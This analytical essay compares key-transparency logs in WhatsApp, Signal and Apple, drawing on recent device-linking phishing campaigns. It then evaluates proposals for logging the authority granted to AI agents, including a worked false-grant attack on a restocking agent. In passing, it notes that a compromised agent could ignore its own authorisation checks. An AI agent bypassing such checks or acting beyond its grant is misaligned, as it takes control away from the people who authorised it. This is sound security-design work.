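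By June the attackers were also asking for the recovery keys to people's Signal backups, according to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), which attributes the campaign to officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and others working for the Russian military services. In the autumn, they used Signal messages to try to get into Telegram accounts. Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists* (2026) lists the investigative journalist Christo Grozev and three reporters at *Le Monde* among the targets. Hock's *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (2026) reports that the aim was again to make victims add a device to their account. Hock could not establish whether any of the attempts in Germany had succeeded.

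### Why the directory is honest

In a device-linking scam, Alice's own phone approves the attacker's device, and the server handles it like any new laptop. The attacker can then read her messages even while the directory, the log and the auditors all work correctly. This differs from a key substitution, in which the server gives Bob a key that Alice never approved.

Bob's checks don't reveal the scam either, because when he looks up Alice's key, he gets the real one with a valid proof. Alice's phone also finds the correct key when it checks the log. The Dutch and American warnings both stress that the attackers compromised individual accounts, not the apps or their encryption.

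Black traces fake Signal security alerts by UNC4221 back to 2022, and Signal didn't launch its key log until August 2026. So at least for Signal, key logs don't explain why attackers turned to easier methods. They probably use phishing because it takes few resources and requires no access to the company's servers. BfV and BSI consider the technical hurdles low enough for ordinary criminals.

### Which devices each log records

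An attacker's device can appear in one company's log and be missing from another's, because the logs record different things:

| Log | What it records | After a device-linking scam | After a full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The main phone's identity key | Probably nothing new | A new key |
| Messenger | A key for each device | A new key | A new key |
| Apple | An account key and keys for each device | A new device key | A new device key, or a new account key |
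| Signal | The key for a phone number or username | Probably nothing new | A new key, and sometimes a new number |

WhatsApp gives linked devices their own encryption keys, but its white paper doesn't mention those keys when describing a log entry. Linked devices may still leave some trace that the paper doesn't explain, because WhatsApp blanks out entries when a user removes a device, and the paper describes removal of the primary device separately.

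According to Yen, Signal adds to its log when people register, change their phone number or username, or re-create their account. Her list doesn't include linking a device. She doesn't say which key a linked device uses, but it probably shares the account's key, because she describes a directory with one public key per user, and a safety number combines one fingerprint for each person. Neither has an obvious place for a separate key for Alice's laptop. If the devices share a key, Alice and Bob could compare safety numbers in person and still not discover the attacker's device.

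Apple's log contains a record for each device. The closest iMessage equivalent of a device-linking scam would be to trick Alice into giving away what an attacker needs to sign in to her account and keychain. The log would show the extra device, but, as with stolen passwords, the automatic checks would probably find nothing wrong, so Alice would have to notice the device herself.

A full takeover leaves more evidence. On Signal, the attacker creates a new key by registering the account on another phone. The Star's *Signal promises new security measures after wave of phishing attacks* (2026) reports that in many cases the attackers also changed the phone number. Signal's log should record both changes, but Alice hardly needs the log by then because her app has stopped working. Bob may get a notice that the safety number has changed, and BfV and BSI treat that notice as a reason to contact Alice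 through another channel.

Alice may then open a new account, and the log will correctly list a key for each account. AIVD suggests checking group member lists for people who appear twice, since one entry may be the hijacked account and the other the victim's replacement. The log doesn't show which account Alice controls, so Bob has to call her.

Other attacks leave no trace in any of these logs because they don't require adding a messaging key. An attacker can read Alice's backup with a stolen recovery key, or use malware to copy stored messages from her computer. Black also found several groups using such malware.

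A log can reveal a change only if it records the kind of thing that changed. A more detailed log can reveal more changes, but it doesn't show whether Alice understood what she was approving. Her phone's approval is genuine even if she thought she was joining a group chat, and so would be the approval of a person tricked into authorising an AI agent. SecurityBrief UK, reporting on Gen's review of the first half of 2026, describes GhostPairing and several other threats as abuses of access that appears legitimate.

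### What a visible entry is worth

A log that lists devices would still be useful to Alice, although it couldn't have prevented the attack. Even if she approved the device by mistake, a visible entry gives her a chance to find and remove it.

Users can already do much of this without a log. Signal's settings list linked devices, and Google and the German authorities advise people to check the list regularly and remove any device they don't recognize. TechRepublic's *Russian Hackers Target Signal and WhatsApp Accounts, Dutch Intelligence Warns* reports similar advice from the Dutch services.

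If that list comes from the company's server, a compromised server could leave out the attacker's device, and a log would make the omission detectable. A log could also preserve the list's history. If an attacker links a device on Monday and removes it on Friday, Alice's list looks normal on Saturday, but a permanent entry would show her that the device had been there and which days' messages she should assume the attacker has read.

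Someone still has to check for unfamiliar devices. If Alice checks her linked devices once a month and an attacker links one at a random time, it will stay linked for about 15 days on average. If her phone prompted her a day after each link to confirm that she still recognised the device, she could cut that to one day. But the attacker may have copied weeks of old messages in the first few minutes, and removing the device doesn't delete those copies.

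More frequent reminders would also be easier to ignore, and they would make fake alerts more convincing. Attackers already imitate such alerts. In March, the FBI and CISA published examples of phishing messages, one of which claims that an unknown Samsung phone has joined the victim's account and asks the victim to reply with a command to cancel.

### Warnings before approval

The app makers have mostly tried to stop people from approving the attacker's device. Signal had already strengthened its apps against this kind of phishing when Google published its report in February 2025. Meta (2026) announced in March that WhatsApp would warn users when behavioural signals suggested a linking request was suspicious, and show them where the request came from. Unlike a log, this gives a victim some reason to stop before the attacker gets any messages.

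Signal's next changes, in May, focused on first contact. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, said people would no longer be able to accept an unknown contact with a single click. According to CyberInsider's *Signal rolls out new protections against impersonation attacks*, the app now labels profiles "Name not verified" and shows when the user and sender have no groups in common.

These labels should help against a stranger posing as Signal's support staff, but they are less useful when the message comes from the hijacked account of someone the victim knows. Éric Bothorel, a member of the French National Assembly, received a phishing link from such an account in the autumn campaign, according to Meduza. If the attackers had got into his acquaintance's account by linking a device, an automatic key check on that contact would probably have succeeded, and Signal would have displayed a green checkmark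 and "Encryption verified".

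## Proposals to log the authority of AI agents

An AI agent usually gets access to an account much as a linked device does, when the account's owner approves a request on a screen. The approval produces an access token, which is data the agent sends to a service with each request. Several proposals would add a tamper-evident log to this process. Most would record which agents exist or what they did, but few would record who authorised them.

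### What an access token shows

Many access tokens follow a standard called OAuth. South, Marro and colleagues explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that OAuth 2.0 was created to let one online service use another on a person's behalf, even while that person was offline. Their example is a calendar service that reads someone's itinerary from an airline. Agents can use the same method. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), the newer OAuth 2.1 already works with the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data.

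Suppose Alice wants her agent to add meetings to her calendar. She signs in to an authorisation server, sees what the agent is asking for and agrees, and the server issues a token. The calendar service is the relying party, the one that has to decide whether to accept the agent's request. An example token in Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, would tell the service:

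- which server issued the token
- which agent it is for
- which service may accept it
- what the agent may do, in this case write to the calendar
- when the permission expires

An extension to OAuth can also name the person the agent is acting for, and any other agents in between.

The service can check all this, but it can't tell from the token what instructions the developer gave the agent, or whether Alice understood what she approved. A service that only reads the token also won't learn if Alice later withdraws her permission. And if the server issued a token Alice had never approved, the service would accept it and Alice might never find out.

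### Separate credentials for user, agent and delegation

South and colleagues propose three tokens, so that a service can distinguish Alice from her agent and see how they are connected:

| Token | Contents |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about Alice, as in an ordinary web login |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent, and optionally its capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems |
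| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation |

Alice signs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. She registers the agent there, or the company that supplies the agent registers it in the background. She then signs the delegation token herself. This token can refer to the other two tokens by their hashes, which would prevent anyone from attaching it to a different agent.

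South and colleagues call the arrangement auditable, meaning that all parties can verify that nobody has altered the credentials. A ticket seller can check the tokens an agent presents, but Alice can't check a token she has never seen, and the framework has no common log where she could look for one. The OpenID provider sees much more than Alice or the seller. South and colleagues warn that it could follow an agent from service to service and become a single point of surveillance. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements the agent can present without involving a central provider, would reduce this risk.

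Alice's signature also doesn't prove that the limits are the ones she wanted. In one example, a user writes that an agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial folders. A language model translates this into formal rules, and the user reviews them before the agent starts. South and colleagues acknowledge that the user may miss a subtle mistake, and that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

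Reliable records of authority matter legally because, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that a third party reasonably thought the agent was allowed to perform. South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need to rely on appearances. This would work best if sellers could also see revocations. Otherwise, Alice might cancel her agent's permission and still have to pay for tickets it bought the next day.

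### A standard for log receipts

Several of the agent proposals build on SCITT, a general design for logging signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how it works:

1. An issuer signs a statement, for example that a piece of software has passed a security test.
2. A transparency service verifies the signature and checks the statement against its registration rules, which it must also publish in the log.
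3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. Anyone who has the service's public key can verify the receipt without contacting the log.

The receipt saves the relying party a query, but it only covers the moment when the service issued it, so a receipt from Monday can't show whether the issuer withdrew the statement on Tuesday. Birkholz and colleagues point out that SCITT, like certificate logs, makes dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't stop them.

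SCITT became an IETF Proposed Standard in June 2026, which means that the organisation's members reached consensus on it. They considered it for software supply chains, though the format can hold statements about anything. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, is a companion standard that defines the receipts, and it lists encrypted messaging among the earlier uses of transparency. The proposals for agents, by contrast, are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which carry no IETF endorsement.

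### AGTP-LOG

AGTP-LOG is the log for the Agent Transfer Protocol, which Hood is developing at a company called Nomotic. An organisation called a governance platform creates each agent's identity by signing a document, the Agent Genesis. The hash of this document becomes the agent's permanent ID. The log has to accept five kinds of statement:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Issued | The platform has created the agent's identity |
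| Suspended | The platform has suspended the agent |
| Reinstated | The agent is active again |
| Deprecated | The platform has marked the agent as deprecated |
| Revoked | The platform has retired the agent's ID |

All five statements concern the agent's identity. None of them records that Alice has allowed the agent to spend $200, or that she has since withdrawn that permission. Revocation retires the whole agent, so it can't cancel a single permission. Hood also gives platforms the option of logging an agent's certificates, which services can use to enforce limits on what the agent does. The list of statements is extensible, so someone could add one for grants of permission.

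The governance platform runs the log and is the only party allowed to submit entries. Hood chose this so that an agent can't forge or omit parts of its own record. This is an advantage over logs that agents write about themselves, but the platform is still recording its own decisions. If it registered an agent in Alice's name without asking her, she couldn't add an objection. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could log a fraudulent identity, refuse valid statements, backdate entries or show different people different logs. The planned defences are witnesses, as in Parakeet, and monitors who would look for conflicting tree heads. A future version is supposed to specify both roles.

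Each agent's Agent Genesis document contains a receipt. A relying party reads the log's address from the document, fetches the current tree head, and checks the platform's signature and the inclusion proof. If the log is offline, the relying party may use the receipt with the last tree head it knows. Either way, it learns that the platform logged the agent's creation. Hood's steps don't include checking for a later suspension or revocation, although the main protocol may cover that.

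There is also a circular dependency in how the platform creates the ID. The log accepts a new agent only if the statement already contains the correct ID, but Hood also says that the platform must put the log's receipt into the Agent Genesis before hashing the Agent Genesis to compute the ID. Leaving the receipt out of the hash would probably solve this.

Alice has almost no way to monitor entries made in her name. The log indexes statements by the agent's ID, so she would have to know that an agent existed before she could look up its statements. The public can request receipts, proofs and tree heads, but Hood defines no operation that lists the log's entries. A monitor could therefore confirm that the log was append-only but could not read what the platform had added.

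This version of the draft dates from May 2026 and was due to expire on 27 November.

### The Agent Name Service

At least one registry of AI agents with a transparency log is already operating. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, runs it and says every registered agent has a log entry. The registry uses the Agent Name Service, which *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to link each agent to a domain. An agent's name includes its version number, as in ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com.

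A developer registers an agent by submitting a description and proving control of the domain. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* explains that the agent then receives two certificates and becomes active once its log entry exists. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new log entry.

The log records which agent belongs to which domain, but not what anyone has authorised the agent to do. If the agent acts for a person, a separate token carries that person's authorisation. A ticket seller could use the log to identify Alice's agent, but would need the token to check whether Alice had agreed to the purchase.

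Outsiders can see more in this design than in AGTP-LOG. Anyone can request an agent's complete history without an account, and independent services can subscribe to new entries. The design also includes integrity monitors, which compare an agent's live domain records and published description with the log and should detect a changed domain record within 24 hours. The monitors can report a mismatch but can't revoke anything themselves.

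Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a company whose payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's agent. An attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. The log gives limited protection against this, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain and could register an agent there, and the resulting entry would be correct. Registrants can add stronger evidence of who they are, such as an international company identifier, but the basic registration doesn't require it.

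Relying parties don't have to consult the log. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking, Bronze, Silver and Gold, and only Gold includes consulting the log. If the log is unavailable, the relying party falls back to a lower level and records that it did so. One company may run both the registry and the log, in which case an intruder could forge events with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the tree head on a distributed ledger. This would make it hard to backdate or rewrite entries, but a false entry would still look valid.

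GoDaddy describes its registry as a production system, but doesn't seem to have published how many agents it lists. According to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*, the company intends to hand over an implementation to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

### Grants signed by the user

The proposal closest to a log of grants is Nelson (2026), *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*. What Nelson calls a delegation receipt is the grant itself, not a proof from a log. It works like this:

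1. The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, shows Alice the permissions it wants, the time limit, any absolute prohibitions and the instructions it will give the agent.
2. Alice signs all of this with her private key. The operator's instructions may appear only as a hash.
3. An append-only log records the hash of the signed grant and returns a timestamp and an inclusion proof. The agent may not start before then.
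4. Before each action, the agent checks the grant. It has to confirm, among other things, that Alice hasn't revoked it, that the action is within its limits, and that the operator's instructions haven't changed.
5. To cancel the grant, Alice signs a revocation, which goes into the same log.

An agent can pass on only part of its authority to a helper. If Alice's agent may read her email and her calendar, it could let a helper read just the calendar. By default, authority can pass through at most three such steps.

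Nelson recommends checking for revocations every minute in systems that run in real time. But an agent may use a saved copy of the revocation list, which can be up to an hour old by default, so Alice's agent might keep buying tickets for up to an hour after she told it to stop.

A more serious weakness is that the grant contains the public key for verifying its own signature. Nelson lists 15 checks, and none establishes that this key belongs to Alice. A dishonest operator could generate a key pair, sign a grant as "Alice" and log it. The grant would pass the checks, so a log of grants also needs a reliable way to link people to their keys, as a messaging service does.

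The agent's own software runs the checks, so a compromised agent could ignore the result, as Nelson acknowledges. The suggested remedy is to run agents on protected hardware and have the operating system block forbidden actions. It would also help if the ticket seller did its own check of the grant and the log.

Even a genuine grant may allow more than Alice meant. Nelson gives the example of someone who lets an agent write to a calendar without intending to let it delete every event. To make this less likely, the agent would first practise the task without access to anything real. The software would record what the agent tried to use, and Alice would approve a list based on that record, though she would still have to read the list carefully.

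Nelson's company, Authproof, has an early prototype that only simulates the protected hardware. It passes 1,305 automated tests, which show that the software does what its developers expect but not that anyone relies on it. In May, Nelson asked the SCITT mailing list for feedback on the draft (*Individual Submission*, 2026).

### Recording actions as well

Nelson's protocol also logs what the agent does, including every request it refuses. Kuehlewind and Birkholz, who work at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, want still more detail. Their draft has four kinds of record:

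| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Alice asks her agent to arrange a meeting |
| Authorization transition | Alice lets the agent write to her calendar as well as read it |
| Action | The agent creates a calendar event |
| Delegation | The agent allows a helper to send email for the next 29 minutes |

Alice's app, the agent and the calendar service each record their part of a request. A shared identifier connects the records, so an auditor can follow the request from Alice's instruction to its result. An auditing service, ideally independent of the others, signs the records and submits the important ones to a transparency log.

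Delegation and authorization transition records alone would form a log of grants, so someone could build that part first and decide later whether to add the rest.

The main argument for recording actions is that authorised agents can still do harm, which a log of grants wouldn't show. Kuehlewind and Birkholz give the example of an agent that sends someone's home address to a delivery company. Without a record of what the agent shared and with whom, that person can't tell whether it disclosed too much.

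Such records are useful only if somebody keeps them honestly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each participant sign a record of what its own agents did, but notes that a signature only commits the participant to that account and doesn't prove the action happened. It also calls for a shared way to link each agent to its principal, since otherwise the records could point to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. So a log of actions needs trustworthy records of identity too. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

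*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the services an agent uses should record its actions. Each service signs a receipt for an action and encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it. The receipts go into public logs that independent witnesses co-sign. A compromised agent could rewrite its own files but not these receipts. The design assumes that at least one of the services is honest. An owner who loses the private key can't read any of the old receipts.

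Two proposals that cite key transparency research also concern agents' activity rather than the authority granted to them. *Right to History* (2026) names CONIKS as a precedent and applies the same kind of log to agents' actions on a computer. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) cites Parakeet and deals with messages between different organisations' agents.

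The main argument against recording actions is privacy. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that prompts and answers often contain personal or confidential information, and that the identifier connecting the records can also be used to track Alice across services. They suggest using different identifiers for different services and putting only hashes in the public log, but even a hash shows that something happened at a certain time. Their draft is a first version with placeholder formats, so it doesn't yet specify these protections in detail.

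Grants reveal less than actions do, and there should be far fewer of them. If Alice has five agents and renews each one's permission monthly, she makes 60 grants a year. If each agent takes 200 actions a day, a log of actions would gain 365,000 entries in that time.

These figures assume broad, long-lasting grants, which are also the riskiest kind. A cautious system would give an agent a narrow permission for each task. If each of the five agents did ten tasks a day, and each task needed one grant for the agent and two for its helpers, the log would gain 54,750 grants a year. Many of these grants, such as permission to pay a particular clinic $80 on Tuesday, would reveal almost as much about Alice as a record of the action itself.

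## From key directories to agent grants

CONIKS and the three live services all log who holds which key, but they differ in what makes anyone check the log:

| | CONIKS | WhatsApp | Apple | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the log records | The keys for each username | The identity key of each account's main phone | An account key and keys for each device | The key for each phone number and username |
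| Who checks the owner's entry, and when | The owner's phone, every epoch (hourly in the paper's estimates) | The owner's phone, when the owner opens a contact's information or encryption page | The owner's devices, at unpublished intervals, if the owner has turned the feature on | The owner's app, at unpublished intervals, by default |
| Who audits | Other providers, with spot checks by phones | Cloudflare | Apple itself, with some checks by phones | Cloudflare, Trail of Bits and Signal |
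| Longest delay before detection | One epoch for a false key, if the phone is online | No limit | Unpublished for a false key, 48 hours for a key that Apple promised to log and didn't | Unpublished for a false key, seven days for a split view |
| What happens on failure | The phone alerts its owner | The app advises comparing codes by hand | The user sees an error in the chat or in the settings | The app says the check is unavailable |

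In all four, other people may use a false key before the owner's devices can recognise it. None of the three companies describes blocking messages after a failed check.

According to McMillion, a well-run log exposes misbehaviour within a limited time, which depends on how old an answer the app will accept, how often owners check and how far auditors may lag behind. WhatsApp has no such limit because nothing prompts owners to check. The company could change this. Proton, which makes encrypted email and a password manager, for example, has software that uses a log to check every key it looks up and monitors the user's own keys in the background.

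### A false grant, step by step

Suppose Alice owns a shop and lets an AI agent restock it from one wholesaler, Northside, throughout March, at up to $500 per order. The company that runs the agent platform also runs a log of grants. Just after midnight on 2 March, an intruder who controls the platform adds a second grant in Alice's name, for a key the intruder holds.

The two entries below follow the format in Hood's draft, which gives each entry an event type, a subject, an issuer, a time and a position in the log. The draft has no entry type for grants, so the event type and the terms of the grant are invented:

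| Field | Alice's grant | False grant |
|---|---|---|
| Event | grant-issued | grant-issued |
| Principal | Alice's shop | Alice's shop |
| Agent's key | 7c1e…40 | b93d…a2 |
| Relying party | Northside | Northside |
| Scope | Orders up to $500 each | Orders up to $500 each |
| Valid | 1–31 March | 2–31 March |
| Issuer | The platform | The platform |
| Issued | 28 February, 16:00 | 2 March, 00:00 |
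| Log position | 48,210 | 51,877 |

The false grant looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know which keys belong to Alice's agents. Northside gets a valid inclusion proof with either grant.

The false grant also leaves the real one working, so Alice's agent keeps ordering as before. In a messaging app, by contrast, a false key usually replaces the real one, so the attacker has to relay every message to avoid discovery. Alice can find the false grant only if the log indexes grants under her name, but Hood's draft indexes them under the agent's ID.

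The intruder's agent now places one order a minute, which makes 1,440 orders in a day and 10,080 in a week.

Under WhatsApp's rules, the auditor would approve the new version of the log, because the platform only added an entry. Alice's software would check her grants only when she opened a certain page. If she opened it at random times, about once every 90 days, she would have a 28% chance of doing so before the false grant expired. Otherwise she would probably learn about the orders from Northside's invoice. The intruder could also withdraw the grant after one profitable day. Alice would then see nothing wrong on her next visit to the page, unless the software also checked past grants. WhatsApp's app still couldn't check past keys when Fischer and colleagues examined it.

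Under Apple's rules, Alice's devices would keep their own encrypted list of her grants. The false grant wouldn't be on the list, so the first device to check would alert her. If she has one device that checks once a day, she would get the alert within a day, after 720 orders on average and 1,440 at most. With three devices that check at independent times, the average would fall to 360 orders.

The intruder could avoid this check by giving Northside a signed promise to log the grant and then never logging it. Alice's devices would not find the grant, and Northside could fill 2,880 orders in the 48 hours before its software could detect that the platform had broken the promise.

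Apple's design also suggests a much faster check. If Alice's devices had to sign every grant with an account key that only they hold, Northside could verify the signature before accepting the first order. The intruder would have to replace the account key too, and Northside would notice the change if it had saved the real key from earlier business with Alice.

Under Signal's rules, Alice's app would also check automatically. Assuming the same daily interval, the intruder could again place up to 1,440 orders before Alice got a warning, which she might mistake for a technical fault. To gain more time, the intruder could show Northside a version of the log with the false grant, while Alice and the auditors saw a version without it. The seven-day allowance that Trail of Bits describes for auditors' signatures would then leave Northside open to 10,080 false orders.

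| Rules and attack | Who notices | Longest delay | Orders | Value at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, logged grant | Alice, if she opens the page | 30 days, when the grant expires | 43,200 | $21.6 million |
| Apple, logged grant | Alice's devices | 1 day (assumed) | 1,440 | $720,000 |
| Apple, promised but never logged | Northside's software | 2 days | 2,880 | $1.44 million |
| Signal, logged grant | Alice's app | 1 day (assumed) | 1,440 | $720,000 |
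| Signal, split view | Northside's software | 7 days | 10,080 | $5.04 million |

These are upper limits. The grant allows $720,000 worth of orders in a day because Alice limited the size of each order but not the total. Any sensible wholesaler would call the owner before selling a small shop that much stock in a day.

### What late detection is worth

Detecting the false key stops further losses and helps Northside recover from earlier ones, since it can identify every order placed with the key. Detection within a day may be soon enough if the orders are for boxes of pasta, because many of them won't have left the warehouse, but an intruder who ordered gift cards may have spent the money within minutes.

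Speed also weakens deterrence. A spy who swaps a messaging key usually wants to read someone's messages undetected for weeks, so a log that exposes the swap after a day spoils the plan. A thief who needs only an hour of access has much less reason to care about discovery the next day, and an intruder doesn't care about the platform's reputation. The log may therefore deter the platform's management, but it probably won't deter an outside thief.

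So detection after the fact does little on its own against fast theft. It helps more against slow misuse, such as an agent that quietly reads a company's files for months. Two additions would make it much more useful for spending.

One safeguard is a limit on total spending. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks each transaction against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit, and reserves the amount before issuing a single-use credential. If Northside limited Alice's shop to $2,000 a day, the intruder could take at most $2,000 in a day or $14,000 in a week. The limit has to apply to the whole shop, because if each grant had its own limit, the intruder could add ten more grants.

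The other is a waiting period. McMillion suggests that apps which easily lose their stored data could refuse entries that are too new. The same rule for grants could let users prevent misuse instead of only detecting it. If Northside refused any grant less than two days old and Alice's devices checked every day, she would get an alert at least a day before the intruder could place an order. She would still have to read the alert and revoke the grant in time.

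Messaging apps can't impose a two-day delay before a new key takes effect, because people want to use a new phone right away. The delay is workable for an agent's grant that lasts a month, but not for one that covers an errand this afternoon. Shops could let small purchases skip the wait.

The waiting period would also have to be longer than the delay allowed to auditors, or a split view would get around it. With Signal's seven-day limit, that would be more than a week. A log of grants would do better with a much shorter limit, or with gossip between shops and their customers. In the simulation by Fasllija and colleagues, gossip exposed a split view in about five minutes, or five orders at the intruder's pace. Gossip may be easier here than in messaging, because Northside could email Alice an order confirmation containing its tree head, using the address it already has for her and without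 going through the platform.

### Did Alice mean to grant this?

A phone can recognise its own keys because it made them. Checking a grant also requires someone to judge whether Alice meant to give this agent this much authority.

Software can do much of the checking. If Alice's devices sign every grant she approves and keep a copy, they can flag any grant in the log that has no matching copy, just as Apple's devices flag an unfamiliar key. This solves the problem of the compromised platform, and Alice has nothing to read unless something is wrong.

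Checking the log doesn't help if Alice's own device signed the wrong grant. Suppose she meant to allow $500 a week but approved a screen that said $500 per order. The log would match her copy, so every check would succeed. The same would happen if someone had tricked her into approving a grant, as in the device-linking scams.

Careful reading might catch the mistake, but the studies of key verification give little reason to rely on it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside people's online accounts, says that users should know which agent they are authorising, what data it will see, how long its access will last, which actions it may take, and which of those need separate confirmation. That is a lot to check for every grant. The paper also calls for additional confirmation of high-risk actions, such as irreversible transfers and changes to security settings, which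 seems a good use of people's limited attention.

Some authority never gets into a log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces a token or other record, from implicit delegation, in which software infers the agent's authority from an instruction or the context. If Alice tells her agent to get the shop ready for a holiday weekend, there may be no grant to log.

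Even a written grant may leave most decisions to the agent. *Artificial Id* (2026) considers agents that have a standing purpose and choose their own next steps. It points out that having a user's credential doesn't prove that the user authorised a particular action. Northside's software can check that an order is below $500, but not that the order helps keep the shop "well stocked".

Companies have another difficulty, because several employees may be able to grant authority and no single device has the full list. Cloudflare didn't notice until September 2025 that public logs contained unauthorised certificates for its address 1.1.1.1, the first issued in February 2024. A company that uses agents would need its employees' devices to maintain a shared record of its grants. *Provable Authority* includes a similar record of the authority each employee and agent holds in an organisation.

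Automatic checking can therefore catch forged grants, for companies as well as individuals, but not genuine grants that are too broad, which may well be the more common problem.

### Refusing a grant that isn't in the log

Galicer and colleagues note in their slides that WhatsApp can ask people for confirmation when it finds a problem, but that automated systems have no such direct intervention. Northside's ordering system therefore needs a rule set in advance, and that rule can be stricter than a warning. For example, the system can reject any order whose grant isn't in the log.

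Many web browsers already treat unlogged certificates this way. Under Android's policy, common encryption libraries look for evidence of logging whenever they validate a certificate. They also check that the logs that supplied that evidence are currently in good standing.

A shop can afford to be strict. If WhatsApp blocked a chat after every failed check, a wrong clock could cut someone off from their family. A rejected order usually causes only a delay, and the agent can try again or ask Alice. Northside can also choose its own checking software, whereas WhatsApp's users depend on an app that WhatsApp wrote. (For the browser version of WhatsApp, a tool called Code Verify compares the running code with a hash held by Cloudflare, according to Meunier and Galicer.)

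Northside needs to know which grant to look up. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent, which would be enough to find the right entry. Northside also needs a recent answer from the log. If it accepts answers up to an hour old, the intruder can place another 60 orders after Alice revokes the false grant. Accepting only answers less than a minute old would reduce that to one order at most.

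This rule wouldn't have stopped the intruder, who did log the false grant. But without it, the intruder could have skipped the log, and Alice's devices would have had nothing to find. Refusing unlogged grants forces attackers to leave an entry, but the owner still has to monitor the log to find it.

The commercial objection is more serious. A shop that rejects an order may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't check, and a log outage could stop every sale. Cloudflare says most DNS clients, the programs that look up internet addresses, still accept certificates without evidence of logging. A few browser makers imposed the requirement on much of the web, but nobody has that much power over shops.

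Payment companies may be best placed to enforce logging, because they can influence who pays for fraud. If a shop had to bear the fraud losses on orders it accepted under unlogged grants, it would have a good reason to check that each grant was logged. The shop's ability to refuse an unlogged grant is an advantage over messaging, but someone has to set and enforce a rule like this.

### Many platforms, many logs

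Only WhatsApp's log can list Alice's WhatsApp key, but any agent platform, even one she has never heard of, could issue a grant in her name. Hood's draft gives each platform its own log by default. With 50 platforms, Alice's devices would have to watch 50 logs, and an attacker might set up another.

McMillion's draft has a solution for federated services, in which separate organisations each run part of one system. A person's name determines which log to use, so anyone looking up alice@example.com goes to the log run by example.com. Alice could likewise choose a home log for her grants, and Northside would reject grants in her name from any other log. Her devices would then need to watch only one log, however many platforms she used.

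Another model is a set of shared logs, like those for certificates, which an owner can monitor without following each issuer separately. Hood's draft doesn't allow this, because each log accepts entries only from its own platform.

Either model could work technically, but competing platforms would have to agree on it, and someone would have to decide which logs shops should accept. Android's policy assigns each certificate log a status, from "pending" to "rejected", but no comparable list exists for logs of agents' authority. Until one does, the existence of many issuers remains a strong objection to copying the messaging model.

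Multiple issuers also make it harder to cancel an agent's access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This makes sense if two managers have authorised the same agent and one of them changes their mind. But if an intruder had secretly added a grant for Alice's agent, that grant could serve as the second chain, and the agent would keep its access after she revoked the grant she knew about.

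### Business relations and the number of grants

A public key looks like a random number, but a grant shows that Alice buys from Northside, how much she may spend, and until when. Competitors could use such entries to identify a company's suppliers, and a sudden series of grants to a law firm might reveal a takeover before it is announced.

The methods used for keys would hide most of this from outsiders. A verifiable random function can conceal the names, and a commitment can conceal the terms. McMillion's draft also lets operators restrict who may look up an entry. To hide how often real entries change, operators can add fake ones that auditors can't tell apart from them. Fake entries would matter most on a small platform, where someone might otherwise guess which of its few customers a new entry belonged to.

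Lookups could reveal more than the log's entries do. If Northside queried the log before every order, the log's operator would see each purchase as it happened, and a log of grants is supposed to avoid creating that kind of record. Yen says that Signal's app doesn't tie its log queries to a user's account. The same approach could hide that Northside was asking, but not whose grant it was asking about.

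A better solution is for Alice's agent to fetch the proof and pass it to Northside with the order. McMillion's draft allows something similar for anonymous messaging. If each proof were valid for an hour, the operator would see at most 24 queries a day from an agent that placed 1,440 orders. This would improve privacy, but Northside might take up to an hour to learn that Alice had revoked a grant.

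So the privacy objection largely fails when it concerns what outsiders could learn. It is stronger when it concerns the operator, although a platform that issues the grants will know their terms anyway.

The number of entries depends mainly on how long grants last. If 100 million people each have five agents and renew every grant monthly, the log will receive about 17 million entries a day. Existing key logs already handle far more. Apple's was receiving more than 280 million a day in 2023, and Meta's 2025 figures for Messenger imply at least 100 million. But if each agent needs ten new grants a day, the total rises to 5 billion, about 17 times Apple's figure. Adding entries in batches, as Lawlor and Lewi describe for WhatsApp, would help, but auditors would still have to process every entry.

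*Delegation Rights* favours such narrow grants, so that permission for one job doesn't become a general licence to use the account. If Alice's agent placed an order every minute and needed a new grant for each, the log would gain 44,640 entries in March instead of one.

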